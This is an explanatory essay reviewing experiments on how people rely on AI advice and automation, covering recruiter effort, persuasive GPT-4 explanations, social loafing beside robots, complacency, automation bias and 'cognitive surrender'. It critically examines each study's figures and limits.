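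Some of this can be answered, because in the model a recruiter's effort depends on how accurate she believes the AI to be, whether that belief comes from a number or an adjective. The wording therefore matters more for what an employer should do than for whether the mechanism exists. Recruiters also had eight practice rounds to judge the AI for themselves, although the difference between the AIs is very hard to notice in so few rounds, since an 85 per cent accurate AI gets an average of 6.8 out of eight right and a 75 per cent accurate AI gets 6.

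As for the p-value, Dell'Acqua says he registered both measures of accuracy before the experiment. Collins understood that the main measure was the one that included confidence, but could not check because the registration was under embargo. If Dell'Acqua is right, he didn't choose the measure after seeing the results. A ten-point score also carries more information than a yes or no and can detect smaller differences. But it rewards people for being confident when they are right, which is of no use to a firm deciding whom to interview.

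Removing the recruiters is the right answer for this task, where only mathematics counted. Dell'Acqua had in mind jobs in which people have information the AI lacks, and there the AI's score on its own would no longer be the best available. But his experiment wasn't designed to give recruiters such information, so it cannot show that keeping them attentive justifies using a worse AI.

The study dates from 2022. The HBS AI Institute's undated article *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* still cites it as a working paper while calling its results "clear and striking". There appears to be no direct replication.

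### Reasons that persuade

MIT Solve runs yearly competitions for social ventures, with up to $1 million in funding. It received more than 2,900 applications in 2025, and MIT Solve's *Generative AI for Philanthropic Workflows* estimates that reading them by hand would have taken over 190 hours, or about four minutes each. In its 2024 health equity challenge, MIT Solve let researchers test how AI advice affects the people who do the initial screening.

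*The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 228 evaluators and 48 real proposals. Seventy-two were experts (staff, sponsors or reviewers of MIT Solve), and the other 156 came from a wider community. Each evaluator worked under two of three conditions, assigned at random: no AI, a recommendation from the language model GPT-4 to pass or reject the proposal, and the same kind of recommendation with written reasons.

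GPT-4 produces such reasons as it does any other text, by continuing patterns learned in training. They may sound like an account of how it reached the recommendation, but nothing guarantees that they are. In ESSEC Knowledge's podcast *The Human-AI Oversight Paradox*, one of the researchers says that they chose the word "narrative" because the AI isn't really explaining itself.

Evaluators with AI advice, with or without reasons, were 9 percentage points more likely to reject a proposal than those without advice. Seeing reasons made no difference to how often evaluators followed GPT-4 when it recommended passing a proposal or rejecting it on objective grounds, which concern measurable facts. When it recommended rejection on subjective grounds, which call for personal judgement, evaluators who saw reasons followed it 12 percentage points more often. This may be because an evaluator can check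 a factual objection against the proposal whether or not the AI elaborates on it. There is less to check when the objection is that an idea isn't promising enough, so a well-written explanation may be more persuasive.

*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), the conference version of the study, covers 3,002 decisions. Evaluators with AI were 19 per cent more likely to side with its recommendation, especially when it was to reject. Both groups with AI made better decisions than the group without. Adding reasons to the recommendation made people comply more but did not improve their decisions further.

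A newer version is less favourable to reasons. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes its finding that recommendations alone improved decisions, whereas recommendations with reasons did not. Reasons led to fewer of what the researchers call "productive overrides", in which a person spots a wrong recommendation and rejects it. They also substantially increased the number of proposals that evaluators rejected but an independent expert panel would have passed. The two versions differ on whether advice with reasons is better than no advice, but both report that reasons increased compliance without improving decisions.

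Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a summary on a consultancy's blog, reports that people who saw no AI agreed with GPT-4's hidden recommendation 54 per cent of the time, while people in both AI groups agreed about 75 per cent of the time. If these second-hand figures are right, the AI's reasons hardly changed how often people agreed overall. But more of the agreement was on rejections, so the reasons did affect which recommendations people accepted.

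The standard for calling a decision "wrong" is weaker here than in the recruiter study. Dell'Acqua could judge decisions against test scores, while Lane and colleagues relied on the opinion of a panel, which Okoone puts at four experts. Nobody knows yet which of the 48 ideas would have worked. According to the conference version, the AI's reasons may lead people to reject unconventional proposals with high potential, but a panel can misjudge such proposals too.

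Lane and colleagues found the same effects among experts and non-experts, but MIT Solve reports that AI helped novices most. Both can be true if the two groups followed the AI's advice equally often but the novices' own judgement was further from the panel's, so they gained more by following it.

Reasons don't always make people more likely to follow an AI's advice. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as lenders who used an AI's predictions of default. When the explanations revealed that the AI penalised women or borrowers who weren't white, participants overrode it more often, even though its recommendation maximised profit. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. In a second experiment, people undervalued explanations even when these added to what they privately knew and made their decisions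 more accurate. An explanation that contains a new fact can help a person disagree or decide better. GPT-4's reasons, by contrast, often gave evaluators an argument about a proposal they could already read.

Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports a similar risk in medicine. In a *Nature Medicine* study with doctors and lay people, adding explanations to an AI's recommendation sometimes did more harm than good.

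### Too little effort or too little trust

Too little effort leads to over-reliance, and too little trust leads to under-reliance. To tell the two apart, a researcher would have to report how often people followed the AI when it was right and when it was wrong, and how carefully they looked in each case. If a better AI makes people less attentive, they should scrutinize its answers less and accept a larger share of its errors than they would with a weaker AI. If distrust is the problem, the losses should come from rejecting the AI's correct answers.

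Dell'Acqua doesn't report separately how often recruiters followed the AI when it was right and when it was wrong. For a yes-or-no decision, we can calculate both rates from the AI's accuracy, the recruiters' accuracy and how often they followed it. Out of 100 applications, recruiters with the better AI would have followed it on about 7 of its 15 errors and overridden about 18 of its 85 correct answers. They would have trusted it too much in some cases and too little in others, much like the lending manager who overrode the wrong cases.

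The same arithmetic implies that recruiters accepted only about 1 of the weaker AI's 25 errors but rejected 23 of its 75 right answers, which is hard to believe. People who are right 72 per cent of the time alone are unlikely to catch nearly every error an AI makes, particularly when the instructions described those errors as close calls. The reported 53 per cent rate of following is also odd. Recruiters would have agreed with the AI about 61 per cent of the time if they had never seen its recommendations and their errors had been unrelated to its errors. Something in the figures for the weaker AI doesn't fit, so the split for the better AI is unreliable too.

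The recruiter study therefore separates the two failures only with the perfect AI, because recruiters using it had no AI errors to accept. Those results show too little trust, but they cannot show whether recruiters stop looking for errors.

The innovation experiment provides some of the missing evidence. Its group without AI shows how often people would have agreed with GPT-4 anyway, and the fall in productive overrides concerns cases where the AI was wrong by the panel's standard. The researchers conclude that persuasive text replaced independent checking. But an evaluator may also have read the proposal carefully, weighed the AI's argument and found it convincing, which would be a failure of judgement rather than effort.

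The mouse movements that Lane and colleagues tracked do not settle this. Evaluators who clicked more when GPT-4 recommended rejection on objective grounds overrode it more often, particularly if they had seen its reasons. Looking harder may have led them to GPT-4's errors. The researchers note that they may instead have disagreed from the start and clicked around for something to justify it. Because the evaluators were not randomly assigned to look harder, it is unclear whether the searching or the disagreement came first.

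## Social loafing, and whether a machine counts as a teammate

The economists' models treat an AI as a source of answers, and they would apply just as well if the answers came from a colleague. Psychologists have an older explanation, social loafing, for why people make less effort when someone else is working on the same task, and some now apply it to machines. *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) defines social loafing as making less effort on a task in a team than on the same task alone.

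In the late nineteenth century the French engineer Max Ringelmann had men pull on a rope, and found that a group pulled with less force than the sum of its members' individual pulls. The men could have been pulling at slightly different moments rather than trying less. In 1974 Alan Ingham and colleagues ruled this out by having blindfolded people pull alone while believing that others were pulling behind them. They still pulled less hard than when they knew they were alone. Bibb Latané, Kipling Williams and Stephen Harkins ran a similar experiment with shouting in *Many Hands Make Light the Work* (1979), the paper that gave social loafing its name.

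### The collective effort model

In 1993 Steven Karau and Kipling Williams reviewed the research on loafing and proposed the collective effort model. In this model, people work hard in a group if they expect their effort to improve their own performance, their performance to improve the outcome, and the outcome to bring them something they care about. They try less if any of these expectations is weak.

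Suppose the lending manager reads files that a program has already checked. Reading carefully still helps her spot a bad loan, so the link from effort to performance holds. The link from performance to outcome weakens, because the program has usually flagged the bad loan already. It weakens further if the bank looks only at the final list of loans and cannot tell what she contributed.

An accurate partner makes a worker's extra effort redundant, whether the partner is a person or a program, and economists describe saving that effort as rational. When the partner is a program, she also loses the reasons to care about the outcome that come from working with a person. Her own bonus is worth the same either way, but she may want a human colleague to earn more or to think well of her, and she is unlikely to care about a program's earnings or opinion of her.

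Cymek and colleagues list four conditions that increase loafing in human teams: nobody can evaluate the individual's contribution, the task seems to have little value, the partner performs well, and the partners' work overlaps. At least the last two usually apply when a person approves the output of a good AI.

### Searching circuit boards after a robot

Cymek and colleagues tested whether people also loaf when they work with a robot. Forty-two students searched 320 images of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults. The images were blurred except inside a small square that the students moved with the mouse, so the software could record how much of each board they uncovered and for how long.

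One group inspected boards alone. The other did a "double-check" of boards that a robotic arm called Panda appeared to have inspected, with red marks around the defects. Both groups watched Panda work beforehand, and those working alone believed it was inspecting other boards at the same time. The researchers had staged the inspections and scripted the marks. Panda marked all 72 defects in the first three-quarters of the session, then missed 5 of the last 24.

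People working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five defects, missing 15 per cent, while people working after the robot found 3.3, missing 34 per cent. Yet both groups uncovered roughly nine-tenths of each board and spent about the same time on it. Everyone sped up, from about 19 seconds an image at the start to 11 at the end. Both groups also said they had worked hard and felt responsible for the task.

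The researchers conclude that people who checked the boards after the robot kept moving the mouse over them but paid less attention to what they saw. They compare this with an earlier study in which people opened the information they needed to detect an automated system's error, missed the error, and afterwards had no idea what they had read. If the researchers are right, time spent and files opened may seem good evidence of engagement even when the kind of disengagement that matters most is present. But they inferred the lapse in attention from the missed defects rather than measuring it, and they suggest that later studies record brain activity.

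The evidence for the difference itself is also modest. The reported p-value of 0.029 appears to come from a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.07. The one-sided test is defensible because the researchers had predicted the direction in advance, but with only 42 people and five defects, the difference could plausibly be due to chance.

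The gap could also have arisen without any loss of motivation. People working alone had 96 defects to find, which gave them plenty of practice, while people checking after the robot had only five, all in the last quarter of the task. Searchers tend to miss things that rarely appear, as happens in baggage screening and mammography. A third group, working alone on boards with only five defects, would have shown how much of the gap came from rarity.

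Cymek and colleagues name other limits. A partition separated participants from the robot, and they never had to communicate with it, so they may hardly have felt part of a team. People in a laboratory also suspect that someone is evaluating them, which discourages loafing. The session lasted about 90 minutes, much shorter than a factory shift. Cymek told Robohub, in *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks?*, that the next step was to test skilled workers who routinely work with robots.

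Experiments with software partners have given mixed results too. Siemon (2021) found no significant difference in rated effort between people with and without an AI teammate, but those with one wrote shorter and less detailed contributions. *Idle Minds* (Elshan, De Vreede and colleagues, 2025), a conference paper reporting a series of experiments, found that the effect of an AI on loafing depended on whether people perceived it as present and how confident they were in their own knowledge. Cymek and colleagues describe an older experiment in which people filled gift bags with cotton balls. Those working with a robot tended to report less effort but filled as many bags, the opposite of the pattern in the circuit-board experiment.

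### The same check after a colleague

If people treat a robot as a teammate, they should react to it roughly as they would to a person doing the same job. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) used a similar task with human partners. Participants searched simulated mammograms for the letter E, either alone or as one of two inspectors working in turn.

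In the first experiment, neither inspector saw the other's marks, and participants knew that only the team's combined result would count. Effort did not fall in either position, although loafing theory predicts that it would, since nobody could identify an individual's contribution and the two inspectors did identical work.

In the second experiment, the second inspector saw marks supposedly made by a colleague. These were again scripted and perfect for the first three-quarters of the session, then stopped appearing. Second inspectors found 3.05 of the nine unmarked letters and spent 7.0 seconds on each image, while people working alone found 3.21 and spent 7.6 seconds. Neither difference was significant. First inspectors, who knew that someone would see their marks, spent 8.9 seconds on each image, but the difference from people working alone just missed significance.

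These results don't establish that people loaf after robots but not after colleagues. The letters were much harder to find than the defects, and even people working alone missed most of the letters. A colleague who suddenly marks nothing is also easier to notice than a robot that misses 5 defects in 24, and second inspectors did cover slightly more of each image near the end. Finally, a significant result and a nonsignificant one may not differ significantly from each other.

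People do loaf under some conditions when they check work after a reliable colleague. Cymek describes two earlier experiments in which participants checked the quality of chemicals while doing two other tasks. Those who saw the ratings of a highly reliable first inspector checked much less than people working alone and missed more defects. They did not put the effort they saved into the task that was their responsibility alone. When participants could not see the ratings, they did not loaf. In another study, people who proofread a document after a reliable colleague spent less time and missed more errors, but people who followed an unreliable colleague did not.

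In these experiments, people put in less effort when they could see that the first check was good. Being on a team did not reduce effort by itself. A robot's marks can provide the same evidence of reliability as a colleague's.

### Replacing a human teammate

Dell'Acqua, who ran the recruiter experiment, also studied what happens when an AI replaces a teammate. Harvard Business Review's *When AI Teammates Come On Board, Performance Drops* (2024) describes an experiment in which 110 pairs collected ingredients for a recipe in a video game. After six of the twelve rounds, an AI replaced one player in some of the pairs. Over the remaining rounds, those pairs collected an average of three fewer ingredients than pairs that stayed together.

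*Super Mario Meets AI* (Dell'Acqua, Kogut and Perkowski, 2025) reports that this happened even though the AI was better at the game than humans. People also reported trusting their team less and trying less hard. But the teams that stayed together had practiced together for six rounds, and the new pairs had more coordination failures. As with Ringelmann's rope, it is therefore unclear how much of the drop in team performance came from people trying less and how much came from poor coordination.

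A team can do worse even if no one puts in less effort. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), human-only teams did better than teams that included an AI, except on easy tasks. But people with the AI teammate made more control actions, which suggests they were working harder to compensate or coordinating less well.

To test whether having a machine as a partner matters in itself, researchers have to hold skill and pay constant. Corgnet, Hernán-González and Mateo (2019), in *Rac(g)e Against the Machine?*, did this with an assembly line of three workers. In some groups, they replaced one worker with a robot set to perform like an average human worker. Participants earned either pay for their own output or a third of the group's total. Those who worked with a robot produced less than those who worked only with people, especially when the group shared its earnings.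 The peer-reviewed version, *Peer effects in an automated world* (2023), reports the same result and calls the machine partners algorithms.

In their model, shared pay makes the difference larger because workers may also care about what their human colleagues earn. Suppose an extra bit of work earns the group €3, so each member's share is €1. A worker who cares only about her own pay values that work at €1, whoever her partners are. A worker who also values each euro a human colleague earns at 30 cents values it at €1.60 when she has two human colleagues. If a robot replaces one of them, the value falls to €1.30, although her own pay hasn't changed.

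The model also includes social pressure, which here means that a worker doesn't want the next person in the line to see that she has cost him money. When workers are paid only for their own output, neither motive matters much, but envy may still make a worker try to keep up with a colleague. Corgnet and colleagues assume that nobody envies a robot. They warn firms to expect team bonuses to work less well once machines join the team.

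People may still care about whoever owns the machine. *Social preferences toward humans and machines* (2024), an experiment with 1,198 participants, found that cooperation with a machine depended on what people knew about its earnings and who received them. When people had to guess, they formed beliefs that suited their own interests.

A later experiment suggests the opposite. In *Perceived Teammate Identity and Cooperative Behavior in Hybrid Human–Artificial Agent Teams* (Getu, Ivanova-Stenzel and colleagues, 2026), each participant had a segment of a shared task and could help teammates with theirs. The teammates were all programs that behaved identically, but some appeared human-like and others were labelled as artificial. Participants put about a third less effort into helping the human-like teammates than the ones labelled as artificial.

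The two results may be compatible because Corgnet and colleagues measured how hard people worked at their own job, while Getu and colleagues measured how much of someone else's job they did. A person who repeatedly covers for a colleague may suspect that the colleague is taking advantage of her, but she is less likely to suspect this of a program, which gains nothing by leaving her the work. Getu and colleagues' own, more general explanation is that people get less satisfaction from helping when the teammate seems human.

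The label can also make no visible difference. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) had groups of three people and one program play a game in which they could contribute to a common fund. Each player received 100 tokens a round. The researchers multiplied the fund by 1.5 and divided it equally among the four players, so each token contributed returned only 0.375 to the player who gave it, and everyone was tempted to let the others contribute. Some of the 236 participants believed the fourth player was human, and others believed it was an AI.

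Contributions depended mainly on what the group and the participant had given in the previous round. The data rule out an effect of the label larger than about five tokens, though the researchers added this test after registering their plan. Players saw only the group's total, so they could not single out the AI for blame or reward. In games with a single identifiable partner, people often cooperate less with a machine, a pattern that *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) calls the machine penalty. The same review argues that people can respond to what a partner does without feeling obliged to return a favour. Giving tokens also differs from making an effort, so the game tests fairness and fear of exploitation more directly than loafing.

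### A colleague, a robot and a silent filter

Imagine that the circuit boards reach the inspector with the same marks, equally accurate, from one of three sources. A colleague made them, or a robot that her employer calls her teammate, or a filter running in the background that nobody has described as a partner. She knows how accurate the marks are. These are the effects one would expect if people had no social feelings toward machines:

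| Influence on the inspector | Colleague | Robot | Silent filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few defects remain for her to find | Less effort | Less effort | Less effort |
| She wants a partner to earn more | More effort | No effect | No effect |
| She would be ashamed to be seen doing little | More effort | No effect | No effect |
| She fears doing a lazy partner's work | Less effort | No effect | No effect |

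If her effort fell equally in all three cases, the scarcity of defects would be enough to explain it without a social cause, though with the colleague, other motives might cancel each other out. If her effort fell less with the colleague, social motives would be keeping her working, and she would slacken beside the robot because it didn't count as a teammate. Only a difference between the robot and the filter would show that calling a machine a teammate changes how hard people work.

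There appears to be no experiment that compares all three. The checking experiments fit the first row best, because people's effort depended on how good they knew the previous check to be. Corgnet and colleagues provide the best evidence that the other motives exist, and in their experiment these motives made people work harder with humans. Both sets of results can be explained without assuming that people loaf because they have accepted a machine as a teammate.

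People might also feel more responsible when working with a machine, since a colleague can share the blame for a missed defect. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), which used imagined loan decisions, people took more responsibility for a bad outcome when they had worked with an AI than with a colleague. That should make them more careful beside a machine, though their answers about an imagined case may not match what they do after hours of checking.

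In *Algorithmic loafing and mitigation strategies in Human-AI teams*, Inuwa-Dutse, Toniolo and colleagues use "algorithmic loafing" to mean mindlessly following a machine's recommendations out of reluctance to analyse them. This could happen just as easily with the silent filter, where the inspector has no teammate.

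## Complacency, automation bias and cognitive surrender

The inspector who relies on a silent filter may stop looking even though she has no teammate to leave the work to. Human factors researchers first met this problem in cockpits and control rooms, where the machine was an autopilot or an alarm that nobody thought of as a colleague. They call it complacency or automation bias. In 2026 two researchers at the Wharton School added a third term, cognitive surrender, for what people do with chatbots.

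### Watching, searching and reasoning

Complacency means monitoring an automated system less than its error rate warrants. Moray and Inagaki thought it unfair to call operators complacent merely because they missed a signal, and this definition answers their objection by taking the error rate into account. An operator who seldom checks a system that seldom fails may be checking it as often as she should. To establish complacency, a researcher has to work out how often checking was worthwhile and show that the operator checked less often than that.

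Automation bias means relying on an automated recommendation instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, aviation researchers first described it, and others later documented it in medicine.

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) defines cognitive surrender as adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of reasoning for oneself. It distinguishes this from cognitive offloading, where someone uses a tool such as a calculator for one part of a problem and keeps thinking about the rest.

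| | What the lending manager does | What she leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Complacency | Lets the program approve loans and glances at its log once a week | Watching often enough to notice when it goes wrong |
| Automation bias | Sees "refuse" and doesn't open the applicant's bank statements | Looking for other evidence, or weighing it |
| Cognitive surrender | Asks a chatbot whether the applicant can afford the loan and gives its answer as her own | Working out an answer |

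Complacency is the easiest of these to distinguish because it can occur without a recommendation. A pilot, for example, can be complacent about an autopilot that never advises him. Automation bias and cognitive surrender are much harder to tell apart by observing behavior, since both lead people to accept wrong recommendations. Shaw and Nave argue that automation bias refers to specific errors, while surrender is a broader dependence in which the person stops deliberating. This distinction depends on what people are thinking, but the experiments recorded what they asked and answered. The results can therefore show that people adopted wrong answers, but not that surrender differs from automation bias.

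### Attention, and failures that seldom happen

In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued that complacency and automation bias overlap, and that both come from how people divide their attention. Someone with several tasks has to give less attention to something, and a system that usually works is the obvious choice, so on this account complacency isn't a character flaw. It appears in experts as well as beginners, and practice alone doesn't remove it.

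A 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh supports this account. People steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. They caught far fewer of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it kept changing. They had little trouble catching failures when monitoring the gauges was their only task. The account also allows for people looking at the right place without taking in what is there, as the circuit-board inspectors who worked after a robot seem to have done.

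Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick distinguished two kinds of error in a flight simulation study published in 1999. An error of omission means missing an event because the automated aid didn't flag it. An error of commission means following the aid's recommendation although other information contradicts it. Some participants had a highly but not perfectly reliable computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions, while others did the monitoring themselves. When the computer failed to flag an event, participants who had it were more likely to miss the event than those without it. Some also followed its wrong recommendations, despite their training and gauges that were always right.

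They therefore had everything they needed to catch the errors. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious disease medicine, quotes the researchers' conclusion that automated cues make people less likely to make the effort to "seek out other diagnostic information". If the program overlooks a forged payslip and the lending manager does too, she makes an error of omission. If the program recommends refusal because of a debt, and she refuses although the file shows that the applicant has repaid it, she makes an error of commission.

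Reliable automation makes rare failures harder to catch, partly because of what people learn from working with it. Suppose the AI gets one file in 20 wrong. With sixty files a day, the manager meets about three errors daily, so she learns what they look like and that careful reading is worthwhile. If it gets one file in 600 wrong, she meets an error about once every ten working days. She could then approve five days' files, 300 in all, without reading any of them properly and have a 60 per cent chance of letting no errors through. A week like that would reassure her. In the economists' models, she had a reason to check less when the AI improved, but she also knew how accurate it was. Here, her experience may persuade her that it is more accurate than it is.

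### A chatbot secretly set to be right or wrong

Shaw and Nave ran three preregistered experiments with 1,372 people, including a small additional online sample. Participants answered seven reasoning problems in which a wrong answer tends to come to mind before the right one. In the best-known problem of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents. It costs 5 cents, and they can catch the mistake by adding up the prices.

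Participants with AI could consult a chatbot, GPT-4o, on each problem and then type any answer they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random for each problem, with a short, confident explanation.

In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could use the chatbot. The second group consulted it on slightly more than half of the problems, and when they did, they followed 92.7 per cent of its right answers and 79.8 per cent of its wrong ones. The table gives the share of problems solved correctly in this experiment and in the third, which added pay and feedback.

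| | Without the chatbot | Chatbot set to be right | Chatbot set to be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no pay or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, pay and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

The chatbot did less damage than the 79.8 per cent suggests, because many people would have given the same wrong answers without it. In the first experiment, a chatbot set to be wrong lowered accuracy by 14.3 points over all problems, but people consulted it on only 52.8 per cent of them. If it had no effect on the problems where people didn't open it, every 100 consultations led to about 27 fewer right answers. So of the 80 people in 100 who followed a wrong answer, about 27 would otherwise have been right, and most of the others would have been wrong anyway. That is still a lot of people to mislead, given that they could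 have checked the sums in seconds.

Shaw and Nave treat the large gap between the second and third columns as the mark of cognitive surrender, but any use of advice produces such a gap, including careful use by someone who can't tell whether the advice is right. A better sign of lack of scrutiny is how poorly people distinguished right answers from wrong ones. They rejected 7 per cent of the right answers and only 20 per cent of the wrong ones. Across the three experiments, when people had consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed it 73.2 per cent of the time, and rejected it and found the right answer 19.7 per cent of the time. In the remaining cases, they rejected it but still got the problem wrong. Shaw and Nave classify the first response as surrender and the second as offloading. These labels are based on the result, so someone who thought hard and reached 10 cents before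 asking the chatbot would count as having surrendered.

People with access to the chatbot rated their confidence at 77 out of 100 on average, against 65 for people working alone, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Those who happened to get more wrong answers from the chatbot were not significantly less confident. In the third experiment, which asked about confidence on each problem separately, people were as confident when the chatbot was set to be wrong as when it was set to be right.

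The second experiment gave some participants only 30 seconds for each problem. Without the chatbot, this cut accuracy from 46.9 to 32.6 per cent. Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, accuracy fell from 80.0 to 71.3 per cent when it was right and from 20.4 to 12.1 per cent when it was wrong. Across all participants, time pressure lowered accuracy by 13.5 points both on problems without the chatbot and on problems where it was right. These pooled figures contradict Shaw and Nave's claim that an accurate AI "buffered" the effect of time pressure, although hurried people still did better with an accurate chatbot than they would have done alone.

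In the third experiment, some people earned 20 cents and a lottery ticket for each right answer, and learned immediately after each problem whether they had got it right. They rejected 42.3 per cent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0 per cent in the other group, and followed slightly more of its right ones, so they were judging the answers better rather than just being more suspicious of them all. Shaw and Nave always gave the pay and the feedback together, so it is unclear whether one or both caused the improvement.

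Even so, participants who received pay and feedback were 19 points less accurate when the chatbot was wrong than on the problem they solved without it. In the other group, the gap was 12 points. Pay and feedback raised accuracy in every condition, but most when there was no chatbot to consult. These comparisons are rough because each participant solved only one problem without the chatbot.

People who had more trust in AI followed its wrong answers more often, while those who scored higher on a short intelligence test or enjoyed thinking hard were better at resisting them.

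### Giving up "I don't know"

The participants in these experiments had to give an answer. At work, people can often say they can't tell and pass the case on. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments, with 3,132 participants, that tested whether AI advice changes how often people say they don't know.

Everyone got the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They could leave any question blank or write that they didn't know. The researchers wanted questions on which a language model would invent an answer, so they picked details that people seldom write about online. Their model, Step 3.5 Flash, was wrong almost every time.

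In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36 per cent of the questions, while people who could ask the AI declined 6 per cent. When the experiment was repeated with prerecorded AI answers, the figures were 44 and 3 per cent. The other three experiments also varied pay. Some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. In the fifth experiment, the AI's answer appeared beside every question whether people wanted it or not.

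| | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Right, no AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI on request, no pay (third experiment) | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| The same, with pay | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| AI on request, no pay (fourth experiment) | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| The same, with pay and a reminder at each question | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| AI shown automatically, no pay (fifth experiment) | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
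| The same, with pay and reminders | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so the AI must have replaced some right answers, or lucky guesses, with wrong ones. Their confidence, measured only in the third experiment, rose from 30 to 76 out of 100 without pay and from 38 to 74 with pay.

Under the payment rule, answering made sense only if a person thought she was more likely to be right than wrong. At the rates in the fourth experiment, a person without AI would have lost about 3 cents over the six questions and a person with AI about 36, while declining every question would have cost nothing. Pay made people ask the AI less often (4.5 times out of six instead of 5.3 in the fourth experiment) and made those with AI more accurate. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that pay would increase "I don't know" answers less when AI was available, but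 none of the three experiments that tested this showed any sign of it. Where pay raised the share of declined questions, the increase was similar with and without AI, so the large gap between the two groups remained.

Participants could have been relying sensibly on what they believed was a good tool. The researchers rule this out because the AI was usually wrong, but participants didn't know that, and nobody told them after each question whether they had been right. Someone who believed that a chatbot knows more about films than she does had good reason to stop saying "I don't know", and outside the experiment that belief might have been correct. When the researchers put the questions to three leading commercial models, all three failed on the hardest but often answered the other five correctly.

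Low effort may also explain part of the drop. The researchers counted blanks and random typing as declining to answer. A participant on a base payment of 30 pence who couldn't be bothered to guess would leave a blank if she had no AI and copy the AI's answer if she had one, even if her judgement of what she knew hadn't changed.

The study therefore shows that having an answer available can stop people from saying "I don't know", even when the answer is bad. It can't show how often this happens in ordinary use, where most answers may be right, or whether people would be worse off overall. Marcoccia and colleagues say that nobody has tested whether people's willingness to say "I don't know" falls as much when the AI is usually correct. They also didn't record whether participants looked anything up elsewhere.

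This deference is unusual compared with the findings of older research on advice. People in those studies typically moved only about a third of the way from their own estimate toward an adviser's, even though averaging the two would have been more accurate. One likely reason for the difference is that they had an estimate of their own to defend, while few people already have an opinion about a detail like the figurehead on a cartoon pirate ship.

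### Teachers and doctors

In one study, experience only partly protected radiologists from being misled by wrong recommendations. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes how Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82 to 46 per cent among very experienced ones.

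That study doesn't show whether the radiologists would have deferred just as much to a colleague. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested this with 1,339 Greek schoolteachers. Each saw a pupil's exercise, a list of which of its five answers were correct, and a mark of 5 out of 10, which the researchers attributed at random to a colleague or an AI system. The mark was either too harsh (four answers were correct, so a fair mark was 8) or too lenient (only one was correct, so a fair mark was 2). The teachers then gave their own mark.

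When the mark was too harsh, teachers' final marks were an average of 1.38 points from the fair mark if they thought a colleague had given the harsh one, and 1.58 points if they thought an AI had. That is a difference of 0.20 points, or about 14 per cent. After adjusting for differences between teachers and regions, the researchers estimated the effect of the AI label at 0.30 points, or 22 per cent. When the mark was too lenient, the label made no significant difference.

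The label explains little of the error. A teacher who left the harsh mark unchanged would have been 3 points off, so teachers corrected only about half of the error even when they thought a colleague had made it. They did worse with lenient marks, ending up 1.8 to 1.9 points off. In both cases the right answers were already marked for them, and they only had to count them. Most of the failure looks like anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number one sees, and a colleague's number has almost the same effect as a machine's.

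Goulas and colleagues attribute the effect of the label to teachers seeing the harsh AI as competent. But they asked about competence after the teachers had given their marks, and they report that teachers rated the AI as less able than a colleague in both situations. Only teachers who were younger, more educated or more at ease with technology showed a clear effect, though the researchers warn that the differences between the groups are uncertain. The teachers had little reason to make an effort, since the marks didn't affect any pupil and the reward was a 50-cent donation to charity.

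*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial run in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on using language models and judging their output, which might be expected to protect them from automation bias. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as their usual reference works. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

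Other doctors, who didn't know which group each answer came from, scored the reasoning. The group with sound recommendations averaged 84.9 per cent and the group with planted errors 73.3 per cent, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. The first group's leading diagnosis was right in 90.5 per cent of cases and the second group's in 76.1 per cent.

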